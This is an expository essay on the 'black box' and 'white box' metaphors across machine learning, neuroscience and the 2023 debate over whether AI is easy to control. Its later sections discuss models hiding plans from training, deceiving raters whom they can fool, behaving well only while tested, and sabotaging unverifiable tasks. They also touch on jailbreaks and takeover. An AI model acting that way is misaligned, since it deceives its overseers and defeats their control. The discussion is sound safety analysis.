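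The two senses agree only about the user of the closed model. Rudin would also call the loan tree a black box because it is secret, but the bank could change that by publishing three lines of text. If the developer of the closed model published its weights, every user could become a white-box tester, but nobody would have an explanation of the model. "Opening the black box" can therefore mean publishing the weights, which a company could do tomorrow, or explaining the model, which nobody yet knows how to do.

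An applicant may be able to work out the bank's rules without its help. She enters debts of 0 and finds that the service refuses an income of 0 and accepts one of 100,000 euros. By repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range, she can find the income limit to the exact euro in 17 tries. Another 17 give her the limit on debts. She can now predict the bank's decisions, unless there is another rule she did not think to test, such as one for incomes above 500,000. Rudin points out that the risk of this kind of copying gives owners of simple secret models a reason to make them complicated. A model that is a black box because it is secret may then also become one because it is complicated.

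### Critics of the metaphor

In 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that nobody understands how large AI models work. Robin Hill, also a computer scientist, replied on the website of Communications of the ACM that people know exactly how deep learning works, and that it is "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". She argues that it looks mysterious only because people try to fit the results into familiar concepts. For example, they are puzzled when a network that recognises dogs has no units for a wet nose, ears or fur. But people may themselves recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without being able to say so, and there is no reason to expect a network to use the features that people list. Hill adds that we would be surprised to find a network using blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, which past Western societies used to explain personality.

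Hill and Tech Policy Press are right about the calculation, but that does not answer Welsh's argument. Her argument is good against expecting a unit for wet noses, but weaker against explanation in general, because people can learn new concepts. Doctors once explained disease by the same four fluids, and now explain much of it by bacteria and viruses, which were unknown then. An explanation of a network could likewise use unfamiliar concepts.

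Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object that people use "black box" for both a technical complaint, that nobody knows how an algorithm works, and a political one, that its opacity keeps the public from scrutinising it. They argue that critics who expect to find political meaning hidden in the code make the same mistake as the visitor to Oxford in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to be shown the university, as if it were another building. People can also judge an algorithm without seeing it. Uber drivers, for example, have developed ways to exploit the company's surge pricing.

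The loan tree supports part of this. An applicant who reads it learns that the bank refuses applicants with incomes below 30,000 euros, but not whether that limit is fair. If the bank has refused nearly everyone on her street, she can complain about that without seeing the tree. Still, the technical facts often matter to the political complaint. A defendant who does not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge cannot ask the judge to consider that omission.

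Hatherley and colleagues distinguish the technical side of the black box problem in medicine from its ethical side, and they reject the idea that it is a single problem with a single solution. A doctor who knows how reliable a model has been for similar patients can have good reason to follow its advice without an explanation.

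## What the terms mean in neuroscience

A doctor who follows a reliable model without an explanation treats it much as some psychologists once treated the mind. Behaviourists, who were most influential in the first half of the twentieth century, studied what happens to an animal and what it then does, and left out whatever goes on in between. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), B. F. Skinner separated behaviour that an observable stimulus sets off, as when a dog salivates at the smell of meat, from behaviour with no such stimulus, as when a rat wanders over to a lever and presses it. An experimenter can make the rat press more often by giving it food after each press, without needing a theory of its brain.

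The historian Lily Kay wrote in 2001 that behaviourists had "black-boxed" the mind, and she credited McCulloch and Pitts with bringing it back into the laboratory in 1943. In 1944 Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote to Wiener about modelling psychological functions as electrical systems. He described the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it" (binding posts are terminals to which an engineer attaches wires). This closely resembles the sealed box that appears in Ashby's journal seven years later. Unlike the behaviourists, who were content to study the box from outside, Boring asked what sort of circuit could do the same job.

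Wiener had come to the subject through his wartime work on a device that would predict an enemy aircraft's position from its path so far. Gunners could not question the pilot, so they had to infer his intentions from his movements. According to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994), Wiener gradually came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and then of much of the human nervous system.

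### Gaps in an explanation

Most neuroscientists want to know what happens between stimulus and response, and for them a black box is often a gap in their own account. For example, a diagram of how people catch a ball might have an arrow from the eye to a box marked "predict the path", and another from that box to the arm. The box stands for a step that neuroscientists still have to work out. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls such an incomplete account a mechanism sketch. He thinks a box or a question mark does no harm as long as everyone remembers that the work is unfinished. He worries more about words such as "encode" and "process", because a reader may take "these cells encode the ball's speed" for an explanation when nobody knows what the cells do. Neuroscientists disparagingly call colleagues who rely on box-and-arrow diagrams "boxologists".

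Some models predict what will happen without describing any of the mechanism behind it. Snell's law lets a person calculate how far a beam of light will bend when it enters glass, but it doesn't explain why light bends. Craver calls models of this kind complete black boxes.

In this sense, a black box is a missing piece of an explanation, and it may be missing for reasons other than a lack of access. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out, the map alone did not show how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A scientist may also treat a mechanism as a black box because someone else has already explained it. For example, she can explain a reflex by saying that one neuron fires and sets off the next, without describing how neurons fire. Scientists in the 1950s could not have described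 that in much detail.

At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is 60 to 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) negative compared with the outside. During a nerve impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, because the cell's membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions (charged atoms) through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current across the membrane of a giant nerve fibre in the squid:

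I = C·dV/dt + GK·n⁴·(V − VK) + GNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + Gl·(V − Vl)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents of potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. Each of these three depends on how far the voltage V is from the value at which that current would be zero, and on G, the maximum conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross the membrane. The numbers n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, then m³h is 0.075, and the sodium conductance is 7.5% of its maximum.

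Neuroscientists can derive the impulse's shape, speed and threshold from this equation, as well as the short period afterwards in which the fibre is hard to excite. Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for it, but they insisted that it did not explain the impulse, and Craver agrees. They pictured sodium flowing when three particles move into place, each with probability m, and a fourth particle that could block the flow stays away, with probability h. Multiplying these probabilities gives m³h. But they could have used one variable for sodium, and chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. They wrote that very different equations would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well, so the equation's success was not evidence for this picture. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that tables of numbers could have replaced this part of the model.

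Biologists were slow to find the mechanism behind the 1952 formula. Between 1965 and 1973, at the yearly meetings of the Biophysical Society, prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that they were not making any claim about a mechanism. Biochemists eventually isolated the channels, which are proteins that change shape to let one kind of ion through. Parts of the formula correspond roughly to features of these proteins, which Craver attributes to luck.

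Craver argues that the equation relating the membrane's permeability to its voltage is not an explanation by itself, because an equation does not distinguish causes from effects. For example, the formula for a pendulum can be used to calculate its length from the time it takes to swing, but the swing time does not cause the length. Craver accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley could partly explain the impulse, because they knew from earlier experiments that ions were crossing the membrane.

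Craver argues that we should want more than prediction because we want control. People who know the mechanism behind a regularity can foresee when it will break. For example, they can say why a nerve stops working after a dose of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels. He also describes an experiment in which Daniel Povinelli let chimpanzees use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When the tube had a trap in its floor, only three of seven learned to push from the end farthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept choosing the same end. Their rule still worked, but an animal that has only the rule cannot tell which changes to the tube matter, so it lacks reliable control in situations that nobody has tested.

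An account of how the brain does something can have no gaps and still describe the wrong mechanism. Povich, in *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience*, says that an incomplete account needs more detail, while a complete account of a merely possible mechanism needs to be tested. For example, a complete account of how a slide rule multiplies, using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, would not describe how people multiply.

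Brain scans show very little of what goes on in a brain, but they can sometimes help researchers choose between models of how it works. Povich describes a 2012 study by Davis, Love and Preston, who compared two models of how people sort objects into categories, SUSTAIN and ALCOVE. They used each model to predict how two brain signals should change from trial to trial, one for how strongly a person recognises an object and one for how the person corrects errors. The scans favoured SUSTAIN, matching both of its predictions but only the error prediction of ALCOVE.

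### One black box for another

Neuroscientists who build models also use the terms roughly as engineers do in system identification. They place biophysical models, which use equations for membranes and ions, at the white end, and predictive models, which are general formulas that a computer fits to recordings, at the black end. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equation is a grey box, because they took the currents from physics and fitted n, m and h to measurements.

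Since about 2010, many of the best predictive models have been artificial neural networks. Several writers have complained that using them to model the brain swaps one black box for another. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, makes the most careful version of this complaint. She accepts that trained networks are not literally black boxes, since their makers know so much about their structure, but argues that neuroscientists have gained accuracy by giving up understanding.

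Her main example is the decoder, a program that turns signals from electrodes in the brain's motor cortex into movements of a robotic arm or a cursor. For nearly three decades researchers used a simple decoder from 1986, the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing rate falls along a cosine curve as the intended movement turns away from that direction.

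Suppose a patient wants to move the arm 4 centimetres to the right for every 3 upwards, and the electrodes pick up four neurons, which prefer right, up, left and down. Their signals, measured relative to their average rates, are 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6. The algorithm multiplies each neuron's preferred direction by its signal and adds the results. The first neuron contributes 0.8 to the right, and the third contributes another 0.8 because a negative signal for left counts as right, for a total of 1.6. Adding the up and down neurons in the same way gives 1.2 up. The ratio of 1.6 to 1.2 is 4 to 3, so the arm moves in the correct direction.

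The algorithm also assumes that favourite directions are spread evenly. If the electrodes picked up three neurons that prefer right instead of one, the sum would be 3.2 to the right and 1.2 up, and the arm would move too far to the right. Anyone who understands the rule can predict this error before doing the sum. The philosopher Henk de Regt requires that an intelligible theory let people foresee its consequences in this way, without an exact calculation, and Chirimuuta adopts his test.

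Neuroscientists now believe both assumptions are false. The decoder worked anyway, because in live use the patient's brain compensated for the uneven spread. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues published a decoder based on a trained network. Such decoders are more accurate, but nobody can predict their errors just by looking at a rule. Chirimuuta thinks explaining the network would not restore what neuroscientists had lost, because even its full equations would be far longer and more complicated than the old ones.

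In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists must therefore understand the brain less well. Models are only a means to that understanding. Crook and Kästner think someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can make rough predictions about it, answer many kinds of questions about it and say how to change it. A complicated model might help her do all of this better than a simple one, if someone does the hard work of interpreting it.

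The motor cortex partly supports them. Researchers understood the 1986 decoder perfectly, but that did not settle what the neurons in the motor cortex represent, and they still disagree about it. But the complaint still holds if nobody can interpret the network, so the dispute depends largely on how well people can explain trained networks. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, expresses doubt about this. It cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with its number of neurons, though the worst case may not be the usual one.

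Even without this difficulty, predictions can mislead because a real pattern can disappear when someone changes the treatment, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. The essay's example is L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can cause headaches. A program might learn to predict from a patient's headaches that her other symptoms will improve, but the prediction would fail if she took a painkiller. To find out which predictions would still hold after such a change, researchers have to measure and alter the parts of the system.

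### What neuroscientists mean by "interpretable"

Even a full explanation of a trained network might not satisfy a neuroscientist, because the brain might do the same job differently. Kohitij Kar, Simon Kornblith and Evelina Fedorenko (2022) argued that the parts of an interpretable model must make sense to the person using it in AI, but must match parts of the brain in neuroscience.

An AI researcher may consider a network that names the objects in photographs interpretable once she can show which features of a picture led to the answer "dog". A neuroscientist would ask whether a certain layer corresponds to a certain visual area, and whether the network has anything like the brain's connections from later areas back to earlier ones. A slide rule is interpretable in the AI sense but not in the neuroscience sense. Conversely, a network could have a layer for each visual area even if nobody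 could say what any of its units detects.

The complaint about swapping one black box for another applies best to a network of the second kind, but the swap may still be worth making. Researchers can read and change the network's internals, so they can try many experiments on it before choosing a few for animals. These experiments are informative about the brain only to the extent that the network matches it. Brain-Score, a public ranking, scores models by how well they predict recorded neural responses, but a model could score well using a different mechanism from the brain's. Hodgkin and Huxley made the same point about their own equations.

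Since 2022, many of the borrowed ideas have instead gone from neuroscience to AI. He et al. and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) both recommend that AI researchers adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, by what steps, and with what physical parts. For example, a cash register computes sums by adding the last digits first and carrying, using either gears or a chip.

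In the small textbook network that detects whether exactly one input is on, that task belongs to the first level, counting the inputs belongs to the second, and the nine weights belong to the third. He and colleagues say that AI researchers have concentrated on the parts and paid too little attention to what a model computes. To study a model that deceives people, for example, they would first ask what counts as lying and what the model gains by it, and then look for the units involved.

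Not all methods carry over between brains and artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues note that neuroscientists spend much of their effort on noise, because a neuron's signals vary between trials and recordings are short. A researcher with a network on her own computer does not have this problem. But she lacks the clues neuroscientists get from comparing related species or following a brain as it develops, and a network has no biological ancestors. Mineault and colleagues also cite evidence that artificial networks represent information in a denser and more tangled way than brains do. If that is right, a recording from a network may be harder to interpret than an equally complete one from a brain.

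## The argument that AI is easier to control because it is a white box

People can change an artificial network far more easily than a brain, even though its activations may be harder to interpret. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their optimism about AI largely on how easily networks can be changed. In September 2023 Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, published an essay against proposals to pause AI research. She argued that researchers make AI safe by building it, watching how it misbehaves and correcting it, and that they can correct it well because artificial networks are white boxes. In an essay that month, Pope compared controlling AI with controlling people, partly as a warning. If AI is very easy to control, whoever can afford the most of it gains an extremely loyal workforce, and he feared that power could become too concentrated for societies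 to recover. In their joint essay "AI is easy to control", published that November, they put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at 1%.

Together the three texts contain this argument:

1. Developers can read and change every value in an artificial network, and nobody can do this in a brain.
2. Gradient descent acts on all of a network's internals, so it tends to remove hidden plans that do not help performance.
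3. The reward systems of animals also update brains directly, though more crudely, and they reliably produce motives such as empathy.
4. Researchers can reset an AI, repeat an experiment on it exactly, and apply whatever works to any number of copies.

Conclusion: AI will be more controllable than people.

### Access without understanding

Belrose uses "white box" to mean a system whose internals people can both read and write, which is close to the cryptographers' sense. Parents and dog trainers have no such access to a brain. They don't know which neurons are firing, how the neurons are connected or how strong each connection is, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and a child may rebel by doing the opposite of what she is told. Belrose thinks that if people could read and write a whole brain, they could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behaviour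 they wanted.

Her critics mostly accept the comparison. Soares counted having the weights as a reason for hope. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI researcher Sam Marks listed advantages that people have in aligning networks (getting them to want what people want) but lack with humans, and white-box access was first on his list.

Byrnes objected to a different claim, Belrose's statement that networks are just a special type of computer program, which people can "analyze and manipulate" however they want at essentially no cost. In the discussion under her essay, he asked her to imagine giving a software engineer a one-terabyte compiled program, which contains the machine instructions a computer produced from the programmers' readable text, but not the text itself. The engineer can look at every bit and run the program one step at a time, but Byrnes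 predicted that most engineers would still call it closer to a black box, and that few would say they could analyse it at essentially no cost. He compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He also wrote that someone walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money could pick up the suitcase at no cost, but she doesn't know that she should.

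Belrose answered that the comparison leaves out the gradient. To change the compiled program, she would have to take it apart and work out what it does. With a trillion weights, she could fine-tune the network to do many things without taking it apart. If she feared that hidden bad tendencies remained, she could train a new network only on text written by the fine-tuned one, though this would take a lot of computing power.

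Suppose a network with a billion weights gives a wrong answer. To find out which way to move every weight, an engineer who could only run the network would have to nudge each one in turn and rerun the network to see whether the answer improved, which would take a billion runs. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the slopes for gradient descent, works backwards from the error through the layers and finds all billion slopes in about the time of a few runs. Nobody has a comparable procedure for a compiled program or a brain.

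Byrnes replied that being able to mould a system easily is different from understanding it. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms and flips a switch. If the dial is broken, nobody can adjust the thermostat, yet Byrnes could explain in 30 seconds how it works. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust, but people still cannot see inside it. Language models are like the box because, in the terms used here, people can adjust them but lack human understanding of them.

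So the disagreement is about whether operators need to understand a system to control it. Belrose thinks they don't. She considers gradient-based training sufficient for "good-enough alignment" and described her own interpretability work as icing on the cake. Pope gave Soares the same answer in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He wrote that the white-box point was that training methods which use a system's internals control it better than methods which use only its outputs, even if the person running them has no idea how the system works. He said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

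A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defended a similar view with an example from rocketry. Engineers cannot steer a rocket's exhaust in predictable ways once it has ignited, but they can change the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. This works because engineers can measure the thrust they care about. AI developers care about how a system behaves everywhere, but can measure only how it behaves on their tests. Another commenter pointed out that a drug with an unknown mechanism can only hurt people who take it, whereas an AI smarter than people might not be limited in this way.

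Soares thinks people could eventually understand networks well enough to align them, but not in time. He expects that researchers who look inside a network will probably first see where its design is inefficient, and that others will use that knowledge to build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Belrose and Pope can accept this, since their argument does not depend on understanding networks. It is a bigger problem for people who hope interpretability will later fix the flaws that training leaves.

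### Hidden plans

A boss sees only what an employee does, so the employee can hide a plan. Belrose argues that an AI can't hide a plan from gradient descent, because the calculation includes every weight and activation involved in it. If a model is secretly planning to kill its user, she says, training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. She adds that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and planning a murder doesn't improve the ratings people give the model's answers.

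Pope argues that training tends to find simple solutions. In a network with 100 layers, a calculation that needs all 100 fits in only one position, while one that needs 50 consecutive layers fits in 51. Many more settings of the weights therefore contain the short calculation, so training is more likely to find one of them. A model that recalls its secret goal, works out that it should please its trainers, and then answers the question needs more steps than a model that just answers.

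Byrnes pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts, without her brain necessarily overwriting it. He guesses that brains change their desires through a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. Belrose asked in reply why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. Neither has experimental evidence on this point. The example mainly matters if future AI learns as brains do, which Byrnes expects.

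*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another forum reply, makes a different objection, which applies to gradient descent itself. It argues that a capable model with almost any goal could see that it needs a high score to reach that goal. Training would then improve its ability to score well and leave the goal unchanged. The two tiny networks described earlier show how this could happen. They gave the same answers whenever at least one input was on, and both have zero error on the four training cases, so the slope of the error is zero for every weight in both. One of them gives wrong answers once a sensor fails, but gradient descent would not change either one. It uses all of a network's internals, but only to reduce the error on the cases it receives.

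Large models never reach exactly zero error, so Belrose and Pope can still argue that the circuitry for a secret plan would lose out to circuitry that does something useful. Marks agrees that useless thoughts would be harder to protect from gradient descent than from evolution. But he isn't confident enough in any account of which solutions training favours to rule out a model that behaves well only while it knows it is in training.

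Marks worries more about plans that do help performance. People rate what looks good to them, which may differ from what they want. Suppose a model solves 80 of every 100 tasks and gets one point for each. On the other 20 it can admit failure, for no points, or disguise the failure, which earns a point if the raters miss it and loses one if they catch it. If the raters catch 12 of the 20 disguised failures, the model ends up with 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 points, fewer than the 80 it would get by admitting them. If a more capable model fools them 12 times out of 20, it ends up with 84. The same training would teach the weaker model to be honest and the stronger one to deceive, which is why Marks thinks the problem could appear suddenly as models improve.

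He also describes a model that knows its trainers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button. If button presses and satisfied people have always occurred together, the model might come to value either the button press or the person's satisfaction. Both are simple concepts for a model that knows a lot about the world.

Pope and Belrose answer that human values are easy to learn. Children pick them up within a few years, they argue, so an AI should adopt them well before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Soares replied that an AI will be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope responded that this missed the point, because he and Belrose meant that values are easy for a network to connect to its decisions, as well as easy to know. Marks's point still applies, because if the ratings systematically favour looking good over being good, training keeps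 pushing the model away from values it learned early. So the second premise may well be right that gradient descent removes useless plots, and training could still leave a model that deceives people because deception raises its score.

### Empathy and reward

Belrose takes animals as evidence that direct updating works. An animal's innate reward system strengthens the neural connections behind the behaviour it rewards. The reward signals must be simple enough for genes to encode, and they are easy to trick, yet nearly all people develop empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. She concludes that people could use equally simple signals to align AI at or above human level. Developers already use more elaborate ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model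 trains on those predictions.

Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind compassion, agrees that these drives are simple. He estimates that they could be written in hundreds of lines of code, but he sees little use in that simplicity while nobody knows what the code is. In the comments, Kaj Sotala suggested that simplicity would still help, because researchers who can experiment on AI would need less trial and error to reproduce a simple drive. Byrnes also denies that RLHF imitates innate drives. He says it approximates an adult's sense of humour, for example, whereas an innate drive for laughter might involve hormone levels and little-known signals deep in the brain.

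Evidence from people may also be a weaker guide to training than it seems. Byrnes leans towards thinking that evolution, more than parents, makes children kind. Crediting parents sounds to him almost as absurd as crediting them for a child's four-chambered heart. Marks thinks surroundings matter, because people grow up among others of similar ability with whom they need to cooperate, whereas AI systems may mostly deal with one another and learn to care about one another. He adds that many people become addicts, which looks to him like a reward system producing a drive to trigger the reward itself.

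In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis replies to Belrose and Pope that even a small failure rate would be serious in a sufficiently capable AI, and that many people do deviate. Copying an AI makes this worse in one respect. If 1 person in 100 lacked empathy, a firm with 1,000 employees would have about ten such people, and the other 990 might stop them. If the firm instead ran 1,000 copies of one AI that lacked empathy, none of them would have that motive to stop the others.

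Soares prefers to compare AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having many descendants, but people then invented birth control, so he thinks a model's good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what it would do with more options. Pope considers the analogy worthless because evolution tries slightly different copies and keeps the ones that do best, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Belrose adds that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago would have said people were attached to their children and friends, and might have correctly predicted that this would last.

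The anthropologist could make that prediction because she had watched people living their ordinary lives. Nobody has watched an AI that is much more capable than people, so the analogy supports optimism about such a system only if the motives AI systems show now would persist as they became that capable.

### Experiments that can be repeated

Pope compares three ways of controlling people with their equivalents for AI. The first is to change what someone sees and hears, for instance with arguments, offers or threats. A researcher can try thousands of prompts on a model, which will remember none of them. The second is teaching, where developers choose all of a model's training data and the reward for each action. The third is to intervene directly in thinking, which for humans means something like getting a person drunk.

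AI systems also cannot sue, and research on each method goes faster with them because a researcher can restore the model to its exact original state after an experiment and try something else. Pope writes that a process that cost $50 million and gave perfect control over one employee would be a bad investment, but the same process would be well worth it for an AI that a company can copy.

Byrnes accepts this for language models, whose weights stay the same while people use them, but he expects the most powerful future AI to learn continually, as people do. He argued that even reading the morning newspaper would change such an AI's weights, which would call every earlier experiment on it into question. Sotala objected that someone who had studied him for a year with full access to his mind would not lose all her knowledge of him because he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed that the newspaper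 would probably be harmless, but said the better comparison was with changes over years. He argued that if people could clone an adult, they would mostly want clones of a capable generalist, who would then learn whatever each job required, as a start-up founder does. He expects the same of AI, so a company would test one system, and its copies would then become different from it and from each other as they learned.

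Belrose answered that researchers can let an AI learn in different environments during an experiment and see what happens. She also noted that developers can cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in words or return it to an earlier state. These methods would help a good deal, but researchers can test only a small share of the experiences the AI might have over several years.

Soares's objection applies even to a model that never learns anything new. He expects an AI to notice the difference between a simulation and a real opportunity to escape human control, and language models do sometimes detect that they are being tested. A theory based on experiments may then fail the first time a real opportunity arises, as Newton's mechanics failed at very high energies. Physicists could correct their theory, but Soares thinks nobody would get a second try with an AI that had taken over. Anthropic's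 attempt to suppress a model's awareness of tests by changing its activations illustrates what Pope has in mind, and shows that exact repetition alone is not enough.

### From one generation to the next

All four premises are about systems that people could study in 2023 or earlier. To reach a conclusion about much stronger AI, the joint essay adds that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Marks called this claim his biggest disagreement with the two authors and asked for an argument based on more than a general trust in trial and error.

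Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thinks the step works if each generation shares its operators' aims and can pass them on. It may fail if the operators' monitoring is only enough to stop each generation from doing great harm. An AI held back in this way might do useful work for years and then sabotage the first task that no person could check, such as designing its successor.

The conclusion is also only a comparison. AI could be easier to control than people and still not be reliably controlled, because people aren't either. Pope himself thought in 2023 that AI had plausibly just become as controllable as people.

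Whether a model is controllable also depends on who is trying to control it. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. Pope does not count these as evidence against controllability. He says the model follows whoever acted on it last, just as a ping-pong ball reverses direction because players hit it and not because of an inner tendency. Marks replied that if a developer wants a model never to write racist text and users can easily make it do so, the developer has failed. Marks is right about reliable control, which concerns what the operators intend. Byrnes would remain worried even if everyone could easily control their own AI, because he expects some people to deliberately build systems that pursue goals of their own.

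### Dropping both words

A couple of months before Byrnes asked everyone to drop the two terms, he had argued with Belrose about them. In their place he offered two statements that he hoped both sides would accept:

- (A) It might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model answers "apple" and not "banana".
- (B) People can read all of a language model's internals and train it by gradient descent, and they can do neither with a brain.

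Belrose does not dispute (A), but she thinks it matters little. She doubts that a complete description of a language model could ever fit in a person's head, and compares explaining a model to interpreting a poem, where different readings serve different purposes. She thinks that by 2023 interpretability had a poor record as a way to align models, and that gradient-based methods had a much better one. Sotala doubted the estimate of "decades" and expected a fairly rigorous set of tools in less than ten years.

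A footnote in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* accepts that models are not black boxes to gradient descent, but defends the term because they are black boxes to people. The worry is that the public believes programmers wrote everything a chatbot does. One commenter suggested the message "AIs are trained, not designed", which is accurate and avoids both terms.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

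In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". Belrose had called networks a special type of computer program. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* accepts that AIs are code but says they violate many assumptions people make about things they have built.

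In the supplement's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read every neuron. They accept that networks are easier to inspect than brains but deny that this has led to understanding. They also say that interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that engineers have of a machine they designed, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure. This does not answer Pope's point that training can control a system nobody understands. They answer that point in the book with the analogy to evolution, which Soares also used when he described the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

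A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, judged the book's main claim unproven because it depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critics, among them the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks how human-like an AI's motives need to be. An AI might be safe without anything like empathy, which is relevant to the comparison with animals.

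Statement (A) has held up better than many predictions from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that something complex happens inside AI systems which people "can neither fully explain or predict". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Belrose could use the same example, because the gardener can grow tomatoes without that knowledge.

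Pope had also observed that each new OpenAI model was better aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason for this trend to reverse suddenly. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reported the same trend across several measures, but said the improvement was not enough for the higher stakes that come with more capable models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* likewise reports that parts of alignment were proving easier than feared, and quotes a remark that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Both articles are compatible with Pope's trend and with Marks's fear that it could end once models can fool the people who rate them.

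Optimists still make much the same argument. In the forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026*, the optimism rests partly on interpretability as a kind of mind reading and partly on people's ability to build an entire fake world around an AI. Belrose had treated interpretability as a bonus, and the fake world works only if the AI doesn't notice that it is fake.

### Evidence that could test the premises

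The first premise can be partly tested by measurement. Neuroscientists can count how many neurons they can record and change in a living animal, and measure how precisely this lets them alter its behaviour. For neural networks, it is still an open question whether developers who change the internals get the change they wanted without unexpected ones.

Researchers can test the claim about hidden plans by planting a behaviour in a model, training the model further on ordinary tasks and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They would need to test both behaviours that don't affect the training score and behaviours that raise it, because Belrose's argument covers only the first kind and Marks's worry is about the second.

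Evaluating the claim about empathy requires figures on how often empathy fails to develop in people and how much its development depends on genes or upbringing. Researchers could also train AI agents with a few simple rewards and then see which motives persist in environments unlike those they were trained in.

How much control developers gain from resetting a model and repeating experiments depends on how well the results predict what happens later. Developers could record their predictions before releasing a model and compare them with its behaviour in use, and do the same for systems that keep learning. To test whether results carry over from one generation to the next, researchers could have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one on tasks that the researchers can answer but the weaker model cannot reliably answer. They could then count how often the stronger model learns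 to give the right answer and how often it learns to give the supervisor's answer instead.

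## What theory says about access, knowledge and control

Mathematicians have already proved the answers to some questions in this dispute. Engineers have known since about 1960 that knowing what is happening inside a system and controlling it are separate abilities. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines both exactly. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. Kalman calls a system completely controllable if the inputs can bring the state to any chosen value, and completely observable if a person can work out the state from the inputs and outputs.

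### Steering without seeing, and seeing without steering

Suppose someone has two bank accounts. Money in account 1 earns nothing, while savings and debts in account 2 double every year. Each year she makes a payment u, which is negative if she withdraws money. In setup A, the bank adds u to both accounts, but her statement shows only account 1:

next x1 = x1 + u

next x2 = 2·x2 + u

statement = x1

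In setup B, the bank adds u only to account 1, and the statement shows the total:

next x1 = x1 + u

next x2 = 2·x2

statement = x1 + x2

With setup A, she starts with nothing and wants 3 euros in account 1 and 5 in account 2. She pays in 2 euros one year and 1 euro the next, so account 1 holds 2 + 1 = 3 and account 2 holds 2·2 + 1 = 5. She can reach any other pair of balances too, because the early payment doubles in account 2 and the late one does not. But she can learn nothing about account 2 from the statement. If account 2 started with a forgotten debt of 1 euro and she paid in nothing, the statement would show 0 every year, even when the debt passed a million euros in year 20.

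With setup B, she can work out both balances from the statements. If the total is 5 euros one year and 8 the next, and she paid in nothing, account 2 must have earned 3 euros. It therefore held 3 in the first year, and account 1 held 2. But no payment ever reaches account 2, so if it holds a debt of 3 euros, she can't stop the debt growing to 6, 12 and 24.

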